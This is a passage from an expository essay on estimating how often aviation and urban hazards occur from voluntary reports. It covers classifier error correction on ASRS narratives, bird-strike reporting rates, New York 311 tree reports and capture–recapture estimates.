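Here that is (13.5% − 10%) ÷ (80% − 10%), or 5%. The formula has recovered the share of reports, but not the share of events. Suppose that people report 10% of the events that involve this hazard and 2% of all others, that every report describes a different event, and that the database keeps them all. Dividing each group of reports by its reporting probability gives the last row of the table:

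| | This hazard | Everything else | Hazard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports, as the classifier labels them | 13,500 | 86,500 | 13.5% |
| Reports, correctly labelled | 5,000 | 95,000 | 5% |
| Events | 50,000 | 4,750,000 | 1.04% |

Correcting the classifier's errors reduces the estimate from 13 times the true share of events to about five times. If the two reporting probabilities were swapped, the same 5,000 reports would represent 250,000 of 1.2 million events, or 21%. An analyst could not tell from the narratives which case applied.

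Classify-and-count also understates changes over time. If the hazard's share of reports doubled from 5% to 10%, the share the classifier flags would rise only from 13.5% to 17%. The formula recovers the doubling if the classifier's error rates are the same in both years.

But the correction is sensitive to mistakes in those rates. If the false-positive rate were 8%, the corrected share would be 7.6%, and if it were 12%, the share would be 2.2%. Checking 1,000 irrelevant reports by hand would give a 10% rate a margin of error of nearly two percentage points either way, so even a careful analyst could get results across most of that range. The formula can also give an impossible answer, such as −1.4% if the classifier flagged only 9% of reports, which would suggest chance variation or error rates that no longer apply.

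Error rates measured on one set of reports may well not apply to another. In *The record is part of the task*, Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on ASRS records that contain two people's accounts of the same event. They scored the results with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1, penalises both misses and false alarms, and gives every category equal weight. Classifiers trained on the first reporters' narratives scored between 0.165 and 0.187 lower on the second reporters' accounts of the same 1,530 events. The drop exceeded 0.5 when the second account had fewer than 25 words, and almost disappeared when it had more than 150. If a new phone form led people to write shorter reports, a correction based on the old error rates could be badly wrong.

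### Combining human and machine labels

Analysts can avoid relying on old error rates by checking a fresh random sample of reports each time. Prediction-powered inference is a method for combining such a sample with machine labels for the whole collection. If a label is 1 for a report about the hazard and 0 for any other, then

**estimate = machine share in all reports + average of (human label − machine label) in the sample**

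In the example, a random sample of 1,000 reports would contain about 50 on the hazard. The classifier would miss 10 of those and wrongly flag 95 others, so the average difference would be (10 − 95) ÷ 1,000, or −8.5 percentage points. Adding this to 13.5% gives 5%.

The analyst could also ignore the machine and use the 1,000 human labels alone, which would give about 5% too. The reason to add machine labels is to narrow the margin of error, and whether they do so depends on how good they are:

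| Method, with 1,000 human labels | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±1.35 |
| Adding the example's classifier | ±1.94 |
| Adding the same classifier with less weight | ±1.21 |
| Adding a classifier with 95% sensitivity and 1% false positives | ±0.68 |

The example's classifier raises so many false alarms that adding its labels makes the estimate less precise. A refined version of the method multiplies the machine labels by a weight, here about 0.28, in both parts of the formula, so that adding them makes the estimate slightly more precise. The better classifier halves the margin of error. Without it, an analyst would need about 4,000 human labels to do the same.

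All four margins of error are for the hazard's share of reports. Labelling more reports would narrow them further around 5%, even though the hazard's share of events is 1%. This is Meng's big data paradox again, with the added danger that the analyst may think the reporting bias is gone because the method is called a correction.

Correcting both errors requires a human-checked sample drawn from all events, reported or not. The analyst also needs to know how many events there were and which of them have reports. An unreported event has no narrative for the classifier to read, so its machine label is zero. In the example, the classifier flags 13,500 reports among 4.8 million events, or 0.28%. A random sample of 1,000 events would include about ten that involve the hazard and about three with a flagged report, so the average difference between the human and machine labels would be about 0.76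 percentage points. Adding this to 0.28% gives 1.04%, the correct share of events. The classifier adds very little to this estimate, which depends almost entirely on the sample of events, and an analyst would have to get that sample from radar or some other reference count.

### What aviation researchers mean by risk

Risk usually combines how often something happens with how severe the consequences are, but some models trained on ASRS reports estimate only severity. In *Ensemble machine learning models for aviation incident risk prediction*, Zhang and Mahadevan (2019) sorted ASRS events by their consequences into five levels, from low to high risk. A support vector machine predicted the level from the NASA analyst's synopsis, and a group of neural networks predicted it from the circumstances of the event. A rule then combined the two predictions. The combined prediction did better than three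 individual models in ten-fold cross-validation, where each tenth of the data in turn serves as the test set.

The model assigns a severity level to an event that has happened and been reported. Zhang and Mahadevan describe this as quantifying the risk associated with the consequences of hazardous events, which is accurate if readers notice that it takes the event as given. Suppose that one hazard causes 10 events per million flights, 30% of them severe, and another causes 1,000, 2% of them severe. A severity model would rate a much larger share of the first hazard's events as severe, but the first hazard produces three severe events per million flights and the second produces 20. ASRS also excludes accidents, so the model's top severity level can't represent the worst outcomes.

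A model like this can still help an analyst decide which reports to read first, and tolerating false alarms makes sense for that purpose. *Prediction of aviation safety event risk level*, a Chinese study that also uses ASRS, penalizes some mistakes more heavily when training its neural networks, partly because the risk levels contain very different numbers of reports. It reports a 4.51% improvement in accuracy over baseline methods. If missing a high-risk report is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy for choosing what to read is to flag any report with more than a one-in-eleven chance of being high-risk. But most reports near that threshold are not high-risk, so counting flags would overstate the number of dangerous events, even among those reported.

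The Vanderbilt University research group that includes Zhang and Mahadevan has also trained a neural network to predict hard landings from flight recordings. The recordings contain 186 parameters, of which the model uses 12. If such recordings cover all of an airline's flights, including the uneventful ones, they can show how often the airline has hard landings, which incident reports can't do however good the model is.

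*Natural Language Processing of Aviation Occurrence Reports for Safety Management* describes two classifiers based on BERT, a language model released in 2018. Neither measures risk or how common a hazard is. They assign categories, which safety analysts would then use to assess both:

| | ASRS | Canadian occurrence reports |
|---|---|---|
| Training reports | 50,755 | 152,562 |
| Test reports | 5,937 | 42,446 |
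| Labels | 12 human factors, such as confusion and fatigue | 27 event types, such as bird strikes |
| Top-ranked label correct | 67% | 88% |
| All labels correct | 20% | 70% |

The 20% doesn't imply poor accuracy on each label. If mistakes on different labels were independent, a classifier that judged each of the 12 labels correctly 87% of the time would get all of them right in about 20% of reports. However, some labels were much more common than others, and a classifier can be 95% accurate on a label that applies to 5% of reports without ever assigning it. To correct the count for fatigue, an analyst needs the classifier's sensitivity and false-positive rate for fatigue, which none of these scores provides.

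The study suggests that NASA's analysts probably disagreed about human factors, and that this held down the ASRS scores. Most of the Canadian reports come from the country's air navigation service rather than from people describing their own mistakes, and it is easier to agree on whether a bird hit the aircraft than on whether someone was confused. Disagreement also limits what any correction can achieve. If two experts read the same narrative and only one sees confusion, the true share of reports involving confusion depends on which expert labels the sample.

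### Predicting evasive action

*AI-Driven Modeling of Near-Mid-Air Collisions*, discussed earlier, also describes classifiers trained on the same ASRS records to predict whether a pilot took evasive action. Pilots did so in 67.2% of the records. The best classifier was a random forest that combined the votes of 1,000 decision trees. Its accuracy was 87.9%. It correctly identified 92.1% of cases with evasive action and wrongly predicted evasive action in 16.3% of cases without it.

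To keep the classifier from favouring the larger group, the study used SMOTE, which creates artificial records of the smaller group by blending similar real ones. The study reports doing this only to the training data, but its test scores fit a test set that was also evenly split between the two groups. With those error rates, accuracy would be 87.9% on a balanced set and 89.3% on the original mix. The reported lift of 1.69 is also too high for the original mix. Lift is the share of flagged records that really involve evasive action, divided by the share in the whole test set, so even a perfect classifier could not exceed 1 ÷ 0.672, or 1.49. If the study added the artificial records before splitting the data, some test records would be blends of training records, and the classifier would do better on them than on new reports.

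Classify-and-count would, by coincidence, give the correct share of 67.2% on the original mix, because the classifier would miss evasive action in 5.3% of the records and wrongly flag it in another 5.3%. But if the true share fell to 40%, the classifier would flag 47% of the records. A classifier's count can therefore be right for one collection and wrong for the next, even if its error rates stay the same.

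In this study, "risk" has several meanings. The classifier estimates the chance that a pilot manoeuvred, given that a near midair collision occurred and that a record of it reached the public database. It does not estimate the chance of a near midair collision on a flight, or the chance that a near midair collision ends in a crash. The 67.2% figure is also not a sound estimate of how often pilots in near midair collisions take evasive action. If those who did were three times as likely to file a report as those who didn't, the true share would be about 41%.

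"Prediction" also overstates the task, because pilots write their narratives afterwards and often mention what they did. The topic that helped the classifier most concerned visual sightings, and according to the study, narratives on that topic sometimes include evasive actions, so the classifier may have found the answer in the text. To warn a pilot or controller, it would have to work with information available before the manoeuvre.

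The study acknowledges that ASRS has selection bias and recommends linking the reports to flight or surveillance data. But it argues that reporting artefacts are a less likely explanation for the patterns because its topic model, clusters and classifier agree. All three methods used the same records, and the clusters and classifier used the topics as inputs. If pilots mostly report encounters they saw in daylight, that bias will affect the results of all three.

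### Balanced samples and the analyst's summary

Ihshaish and colleagues are more careful about the limits of balanced data. NASA's analysts assign each ASRS record a primary problem from 18 categories of very unequal size. The researchers took all 44,597 records up to 2021 whose primary problem was the aircraft itself, drew an equal number at random from the other categories, and tested how well classifiers could tell the two groups apart. They chose the 50% share of aircraft problems themselves, and they state that the test does not estimate performance at the proportions found in practice.

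Suppose a classifier correctly labels 88% of the reports that belong to a category and 88% of those that don't. On a test set split evenly between the two groups, 88% of the reports it flags belong to the category. In a database where the category makes up 5% of reports, only 28% of the flagged reports belong to it, and estimating the category's share by counting flags (classify-and-count) gives 15.8%.

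Analysts can correct the probabilities from a classifier trained on balanced data if they know each category's original share of reports. Suppose the classifier gives a report a 90% chance, or odds of nine to one, of belonging to a category that makes up 5% of the database. Multiplying those odds by the category's odds in the database, 5 to 95, gives about 0.47, or a 32% chance. This restores the proportions among reports. Doing the same for events would require knowing the proportions among events, which is usually what the analyst wanted to find out.

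Ihshaish and colleagues measured how much a classifier's score depends on which account of an event it is given. Each ASRS record has a narrative by the reporter (median 178 words), and nearly all also have a synopsis by an analyst (median 19 words). The analyst who writes the synopsis also assigns the primary problem. Models that take word order into account scored slightly higher on the synopses than on the narratives, by 0.015 macro-F1 (95% interval 0.011 to 0.019). When the researchers redrew the comparison group five times, the average advantage ranged from 0.008 to 0.022. Simple models based on word frequencies scored no higher on the synopses.

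Words from the category names appeared in 33% of synopses and 78% of narratives, and removing them from both hardly changed the scores. Repetition of those names is therefore a less likely explanation for the scores than analysts picking out the details that led them to choose the category. Analysts may also have had information that the public record leaves out. The classifier is thus partly recovering the analyst's reasoning. This matters for Zhang and Mahadevan's severity model too, because it uses synopses, which may already include how the event ended. A new report has no synopsis, so accuracy measured on synopses doesn't show how well a classifier would sort incoming reports.

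The effect was far larger in aircraft repair records, where the labels came from parts records rather than from anyone's description. The classifier predicted which part technicians had replaced in 5,792 repairs of a cockpit display. It scored 0.33 using the customer's complaint, 0.78 using the technician's diagnosis and 0.91 using the account of the repair. The customer didn't know what was wrong inside the unit, so the complaint often lacked the information the classifier needed.

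### Generating scenarios instead of counting them

Some uses of language models don't require an estimate of frequency. An example is HaGen, the scenario generator in *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*. The analyst chooses an outcome, such as damage to an airliner on final approach in clear weather, and the model produces a set of contributing factors and a story that connects them. HaGen also retrieves the most similar ASRS reports for the analyst to compare with the scenario.

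One version takes its factors from a separate search algorithm, which scores how plausible they are together. For each combination size, the algorithm calculates the fraction of combinations that appear at least once in past reports with the same outcome, then adds up the fractions. Suppose icing and darkness lead to an emergency landing. If each factor appears in past reports of emergency landings but the two never appear together, the score is 2/2 for single factors plus 0/1 for the pair, or 1 out of a possible 2.

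A combination that appears in one report counts as much as one that appears in a thousand, so a publicity campaign that doubled reports of icing would leave the score unchanged. The study describes HaGen as "not a predictor of event likelihood", which is consistent with its method. Reporting bias still has some effect, because a combination that nobody has reported scores zero. The evaluation also favours the kinds of events that people already report, because scenarios count as realistic if they resemble held-out ASRS reports.

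The tool also omits details of any second aircraft, to keep prompts short and on the grounds that incidents with several aircraft are rare. But ASRS has more than 13,000 records of near midair collisions, and an analyst at Washington National would have wanted scenarios involving an airliner and a helicopter.

### What better language models can fix

Better language models can reduce the first error. They can apply a category from a written definition, without thousands of labelled examples, and search old reports for a hazard that nobody had thought to code. In the running example, a model that made no mistakes would give 5% instead of 13.5% without the Rogan–Gladen formula, but it would not give 1%, because it would be classifying the same 100,000 reports.

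Better models may reduce even the first error less than hoped. Ihshaish and colleagues found that a simple word-frequency model scored 0.88 on ASRS narratives, about the same as RoBERTa, a pretrained language model from 2019. Today's models are much more capable and may do better, but their scores would still depend on how consistently NASA's analysts labelled the reports. In the repair records, changing the model raised the score by at most 0.09, while reading the technician's diagnosis instead of the customer's complaint raised it by 0.46. Asking the reporter a follow-up question, as NASA's analysts sometimes do by telephone, may therefore help more than using a better model.

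Frequent classifier upgrades can create false trends. Suppose an agency replaces the example's classifier with one that has 95% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate. The share of reports flagged drops from 13.5% to 6.7%, so the hazard appears to have halved, although neither the reports nor the events have changed. The agency can prevent this by also running the new model on the old reports and having people label a random sample from each year.

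Language models could also help with the second error if analysts gave them data other than reports. Near Washington National, for example, a model could compare thousands of narratives with thousands of radar tracks to find which encounters pilots had reported, if both contained enough detail to identify the event. Public ASRS records usually lack that detail because they omit exact dates and times.

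## Bird strikes and street trees, where reporting rates have been estimated

Researchers have estimated how often people report bird strikes on aircraft and damage to New York's street trees. Both leave physical evidence, unlike near misses. Airport staff can find a dead bird beside the runway hours after the aircraft has left, and a broken branch remains until somebody removes it.

### How many bird strikes people report

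The FAA's National Wildlife Strike Database collects voluntary reports of civil aircraft hitting animals, nearly all of them birds. Dolbeer (2009), in *Wildlife Strike Reporting, Part 2*, explains that a carcass within 200 feet of a runway's centreline counts as a strike if an aircraft appears to have hit the animal, even when no pilot reported it. The database therefore includes strikes that no crew noticed. The share of reports filed by airport staff rose from about 5% in 1990 to 50% in 2008, mainly because they reported more carcasses.

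Researchers estimated what share of strikes reached the database by comparing it with fuller records that some airlines and airports kept themselves. Dolbeer's companion study, *Trends in Wildlife Strike Reporting, Part 1* (2009), cites a comparison with 14 sets of records, 11 of them from the 1990s, from three airlines and three airports. About 20% of the strikes in those records were in the database.

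Dolbeer also used an engine manufacturer's list of birds that had entered its engines. The database contained 43% of the strikes on the list from 1990 to 1994 (128 of 299) and 83% of those from 2004 to 2008 (247 of 297). The 43% is probably so much higher than 20% because a bird in an engine is harder to overlook than one that glances off a wing.

For all strikes from 2004 to 2008, Dolbeer had no such list. He chose 27 airports with well-established wildlife programmes and assumed that they reported every strike. They reported 29.23 strikes per 100,000 movements (takeoffs and landings). Another 214 airports in the same states reported 6.50, and 281 airports in other states reported 7.11. Weighted by traffic, the average for all 522 airports was 11.29. If every airport really had 29.23 strikes per 100,000 movements, the share reported was

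**11.29 ÷ 29.23 = 39%**

This assumes that airports without such programmes have as many strikes, but airports may hire biologists because they have more birds. The share of reported strikes that damaged the aircraft offers a rough test of the assumption. It was 6.1% at the 27 airports and 7.5% at the 214 others. If the 214 had missed 78% of all strikes but few of the damaging ones, their share would be much higher. Either they missed damaging strikes almost as often as harmless ones, or they had fewer strikes to report.

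Suppose instead that every airport reported all its damaging strikes, and that 6.1% of strikes at each airport caused damage. The 214 airports then had about 8.1 strikes per 100,000 movements. If the 281 airports in other states had the same rate, 92% of strikes across all 522 airports were reported, not 39%. Both estimates of the share reported are too high if the 27 airports missed some of their strikes.

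Dolbeer's 2015 update estimated that 47% of strikes from 2009 to 2013 reached the database, up from 42% in the previous five years, according to AviationPros' *Wildlife Strike Reporting Continues to Increase* (2015). The FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025) cites Dolbeer's estimates that, for commercial aircraft at airports certificated for passenger service, 91% of all strikes and 93% of damaging ones were reported from 2009 to 2013.

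Both estimates could be right if the 47% includes private flying. Commercial aircraft accounted for 85% of reports in 2024. With that mix, 100 reports would represent about 213 strikes, 93 of them on commercial aircraft. The other 15 reports would represent about 119 strikes, a reporting rate of 13%.

### Damaging strikes and differences between airports

Reports of strikes rose from 1,759 in 1990 to 7,516 in 2008. *Open versioned aggregates of the FAA National Wildlife Strike Database (1990–2026)* (Kolomiiets, 2026) gives 24,458 for 2025. The share involving damage fell from 17.5% in 1990 to 3.7% in 2025. The average weight of the reported birds also fell, from 0.76 kg in 2000 to 0.27 kg in 2024, which suggests that people now report strikes on small birds that they used to ignore.

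The engine manufacturer's list helps to separate better reporting from a real increase in strikes. Certificated airports had 3.2 times as many reported strikes per movement in 2004–2008 as in 1990–1994. Between those periods, the share of the manufacturer's listed strikes that also appeared in the database grew 1.94-fold. If reporting of all strikes improved by as much, actual strikes per movement rose by about 65% (3.2 ÷ 1.94 = 1.65), not 220%. The true increase was probably smaller, because reporting of minor strikes seems to have improved faster than reporting of serious ones.

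Damaging strikes are a better guide to the trend than all reported strikes. At 338 certificated airports, reported strikes on commercial aircraft rose from 12.70 per 100,000 movements in 2000 to 41.29 in 2024, but reported damaging strikes rose only from 1.40 to 1.46. If people reported 70% of damaging strikes in 2000 and all of them in 2024, the true rate fell from 2.0 to 1.46. The true rate could have risen much only if reporting had got worse. If people already reported 93% of damaging strikes by 2009–2013, better reporting can have added at most 7.5% to the count since then and could not alone explain a larger rise.

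The FAA also finds that damaging strikes have become more frequent above 1,500 feet but not below. It attributes the difference to wildlife programmes, which work on and around airports and do little about birds higher up. A change in reporting could explain this pattern only if it affected strikes above and below 1,500 feet differently.

Comparisons between airports are much less reliable. From 1990 to 2008, certificated airports reported 23 times as many strikes per movement as smaller general aviation airports, but only five times as many damaging strikes. About half of the reports from general aviation airports involved damage, compared with 11% of those from certificated airports. Dolbeer infers that people at the smaller airports mostly report the strikes that cause damage. But the two kinds of airport also handle different aircraft. Kolomiiets found damage in 26.7% of reports about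 the Piper PA-28, a light aircraft, and 6.0% of those about the Airbus A320.

Among 452 airports with at least 50 reports, those with more reports tended to have a lower share that involved damage (rank correlation −0.44). Denver had the most reports, 11,634, and 2.2% of them involved damage, compared with 11.3% of Sacramento's 4,334. Kolomiiets thinks large airports probably record minor strikes more completely, and warns against reading the figures as a ranking of hazards.

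Reported strikes also varied among the 13 largest airlines, from 6.31 to 59.82 per 100,000 movements. Dolbeer's rates for damaging strikes ranged from 0.27 to 2.54, a factor of 9.4, which is about the same as for all strikes. He gives the factor as 4.1 and concludes from this smaller variation that some airlines are more likely to report a strike if it causes damage, but his rates don't support that conclusion.

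### Why reporting stayed voluntary after the Hudson landing

On January 15, 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of Canada geese after leaving LaGuardia Airport, and geese entered both engines. The pilots landed in the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. The FAA then began the two-part study that Dolbeer wrote, partly to decide whether to make reporting bird strikes mandatory.

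The FAA also released its bird-strike data, after a debate that Phelps calls controversial in *FAA's Bird-Strike Data Released*. Phelps and an article on the Los Angeles news site LAist both repeated the estimate that people reported only 20% of strikes. That estimate came mostly from 1990s records and was probably out of date.

The landing was a huge news story, but reports grew only slightly faster afterwards. They grew by about 8% a year from 1990 to 2008 and by about 9% a year from 2008 to 2013, when they reached 11,399 (AIN, 2015).

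Dolbeer recommended keeping the system voluntary, arguing that a reporting rate of 39% was enough to track national trends, identify the most hazardous species and guide FAA policy. He also pointed to better identification of species and to the fall in damaging strikes since 2000. A mandate would have to specify who must report, because a pilot, an airline, a controller, an airport and an engine manufacturer may each discover the same strike. About 21% of strikes already produced more than one report.

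His argument about species holds up well. According to Kolomiiets, 81.8% of reported deer strikes damaged the aircraft, compared with 1.5% of reported strikes on perching songbirds. Even if people reported every damaging deer strike but only one in ten harmless ones, 31% of all deer strikes would cause damage, about 20 times the songbird figure.

The argument about trends is weaker. A steady reporting rate of 39% would be enough to follow a trend, but Dolbeer's own evidence suggests that the rate had roughly doubled since the 1990s.

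Reporting was also poorest where aircraft were most often destroyed. Of the 49 civil aircraft that wildlife strikes destroyed or damaged beyond repair from 1990 to 2008, 33 were lost at general aviation airports. Yet 85% of the general aviation airports Dolbeer examined had no reported strikes from 2004 to 2008. He called incomplete participation by airports and airlines the database's major deficiency, because an airport without records can't plan for the birds there. He preferred to improve participation through training and existing rules.

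His 2015 update again found a mandate unnecessary, and the FAA's *Supporting Statement A* still describes reporting by pilots and airports as voluntary. Since 2012, however, the FAA has required controllers to report every bird strike they learn of, and these reports made up 9% of the total in 2024.

### Repeat reports about the same tree

New York's 311 service receives more than three million reports a year from residents about city problems. A neighbourhood with few reports of damaged trees may have few damaged trees, or its residents may not report them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, used repeat reports about the same incident to separate these explanations without an independent count of damaged trees.

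The researchers started with 223,416 requests about street trees from mid-2017 to mid-2020. City inspectors followed up 63% of them and marked which ones were about the same incident. After the researchers removed repeats by the same caller and unusable records, 81,638 incidents remained.

The first report shows that a problem exists. If other people keep finding and reporting it independently, the later reports show how quickly reports arrive:

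**reports per day = repeat reports ÷ days observed after the first report**

Suppose residents report 100 broken branches, inspectors reach each one ten days later, and 20 more reports of the same branches arrive in the meantime. Over those 1,000 branch-days, the rate is 20 ÷ 1,000, or 0.02 reports per branch per day, so the average wait for a first report is 50 days. The count must exclude the first reports because a branch gets into the data only if somebody reports it. Including them would give 120 ÷ 1,000, which is six times too high.

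The count for each incident ended when the city inspected or worked on the tree, or after 100 days, whichever came first. Inspectors may come sooner to trees with many reports, and the mathematics allows for that. But an analyst can't choose to stop counting just before the second report, because the number of repeats would then always be zero.

The model treats reports as a Poisson process, in which a new report is equally likely at any moment while the problem lasts. The chance that nobody ever reports it is

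**e^(−reports per day × days the problem lasts)**

where e is about 2.718. At 0.02 reports a day, a hazard lasting 30 days has a 55% chance of never being reported, so 100 reported hazards would represent about 222 real ones. If such hazards lasted only 10 days, 82% would go unreported and the total would be about 552. If they lasted 100 days, the total would be about 116. Repeat reports therefore reveal how fast people report, but to estimate the number of hazards the analyst also has to know how long unreported ones last.

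Liu and colleagues let the reporting rate vary with the type of problem, the condition of the tree, the inspector's risk score and the borough. The table shows their estimates of the average delay before the first report, and the chance of no report in 30 days calculated from each estimate.

| Problem | Delay, Manhattan | Delay, Queens | No report in 30 days, Manhattan | No report in 30 days, Queens |
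|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days | under 1% | under 1% |
| Illegal damage to a tree in poor condition | 15.9 days | 30.7 days | 15% | 38% |
| Root, sewer or pavement problem, tree in fair condition | 111.3 days | 221.2 days | 76% | 87% |

Residents reported tree problems about twice as fast in Manhattan as in Queens, and they reported hazardous trees more than 50 times as fast as root problems. Some neighbourhoods in downtown Manhattan had three times the reporting rate of Queens. Rates were higher in areas with denser populations, higher incomes, and larger shares of college graduates and white residents.

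Counting repeat reports alone would have been misleading. Manhattan had the fewest reports per incident of the five boroughs, at 1.12. But inspectors there typically arrived in 2.25 days, compared with 5.50 in Queens, so repeat reports had less time to come in.

The model's biggest weakness is that far more incidents had no repeat reports than a Poisson process would produce. To fit the data, Liu and colleagues assumed that 66% of incidents could never receive a second report, perhaps because they were personal requests for pruning or because an official had marked the tree as already reported. The delays in the table apply only to the other 34%.

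Some of the 66% may instead have been ordinary problems on quiet streets. At 0.001 reports a day, a problem lasting 30 days has a 3% chance of being reported, so each reported problem would represent about 34 actual problems. Repeat reports on such streets are so rare that the data can hardly distinguish the two explanations.

The researchers tested the estimated delays on damage from Tropical Storm Isaias, because they knew roughly when it happened: the storm hit New York around noon on August 4, 2020. They sorted incidents from the next ten days into 30 groups by predicted delay. The correlation between predicted and actual delays was 0.88 for the groups but only 0.20 for individual incidents. The model is therefore much better at comparing neighbourhoods than at estimating when a single branch fell. The test also covers only damage that somebody reported, so it can't show how much was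 never reported.

### Estimating the total from two lists

If two organisations keep separate lists of the same kind of event, the overlap can show how many events both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals.

Suppose that one list has 120 events, another has 80, and 24 are on both. The first list contains 24 of the 80 events on the second, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all events, there were 120 ÷ 0.3, or 400:

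**total = events on list 1 × events on list 2 ÷ events on both**

The two lists contain 176 different events, so an estimated 224 are on neither. Chapman's version of the formula corrects a tendency to overestimate when the overlap is small, by adding one to each number and subtracting one at the end. It gives 121 × 81 ÷ 25 − 1, or 391 events in total, with a 95% interval of about 280 to 500.

That interval assumes that being on one list makes an event neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Serious events usually have a better chance of getting onto both, which makes the estimate too low. The following events would produce exactly the same lists:

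| | Actual events | On list 1 | On list 2 | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 100 | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Minor | 700 | 70 | 40 | 4 |
| Total | 800 | 120 | 80 | 24 |

Within each row, the two lists are independent. Applying the formula to each row gives the correct totals of 100 and 700, but applying it to the combined lists gives 400, half the true number. An analyst can fix this if both lists record severity. If the difference is something nobody recorded, such as whether the crew had time to write a report, the estimate will still be too low. The estimate will be too high if people who report to one system don't bother with the other, because the overlap is then too small.

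Dolbeer's search for deer strikes from 1990 to 2008 shows how this might work with real lists. He found 457 in an FAA database of accidents and incidents and 779 in the wildlife database, with 291 in both. He calculated that the wildlife database held 82% of the 945 strikes in the two databases combined. Capture–recapture gives an estimated total of about 1,223, of which the wildlife database held 64%. This estimate is probably too low, because both databases are likely to over-represent serious strikes and some of the wildlife database's records came from the same FAA forms used for the other database.

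The method also requires accurate matching. Dolbeer could match deer strikes because they are rare and the records identify them. When a system removes names, exact dates and flight numbers to protect reporters, analysts will miss some matches. If they found only 16 of the 24 matches in the first example, the estimate would rise from 400 to 600. If they found all 24 but also wrongly paired eight other events, it would fall to 300.

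### Applying the methods to near misses

A near miss lasts seconds, so the rate of reports per day has no useful meaning. Only the people who were there can report it. Repeat reports could still be informative if those people decided independently whether to report, but two pilots in the same cockpit usually discuss what happened. Liu and colleagues warn against using their method where potential reporters are likely to talk to each other, and give bed bugs in an apartment as an example.

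Joint reporting can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose that 1,000 near misses occur and crews report 100 of them, with both pilots filing in 50 cases and one pilot in the other 50. An analyst who treated the pilots as independent would look for the probability *q* that makes two reports as common as one:

***q*² = 2 × *q* × (1 − *q*)**

The solution is two-thirds, which would imply that only one near miss in nine goes unreported. The analyst would estimate 113 near misses when 1,000 had occurred.

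Counting each crew as one reporter would remove this error, and the crews of two aircraft are less likely to confer. Their reports would still not be independent, because both crews have a reason to file when the encounter is frightening or when a controller tells them both about it.

Capture–recapture has the same problem. Several systems hold reports of the same close calls near Washington National, but airlines forward many of their pilots' reports to ASRS, so one decision to report can put an event on two lists. If every event on the second list were a copy from the first, the formula would estimate a total equal to the number of events on the first list, however many events went unreported. Analysts would have to remove the copies before applying the formula. NASA's staff, who already merge reports of the same event, could match the reports before removing the identifying details, and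 then publish only the totals.

The repeat-report method works better for hazards that stay in place than for near misses. A misleading taxiway marking can confuse crews for months, and crews on different days have little chance to confer. If 50,000 crews passed the marking between the first report and the repair, and five of them reported it, the reporting rate would be one per 10,000 crews. With 500 crews passing a day, the first report would take an average of 20 days to arrive. Five repeat reports of one marking give only a rough estimate, so analysts would have to combine data from many similar hazards. They would also have to stop counting whenever an official alert went out, because it might prompt more reports.
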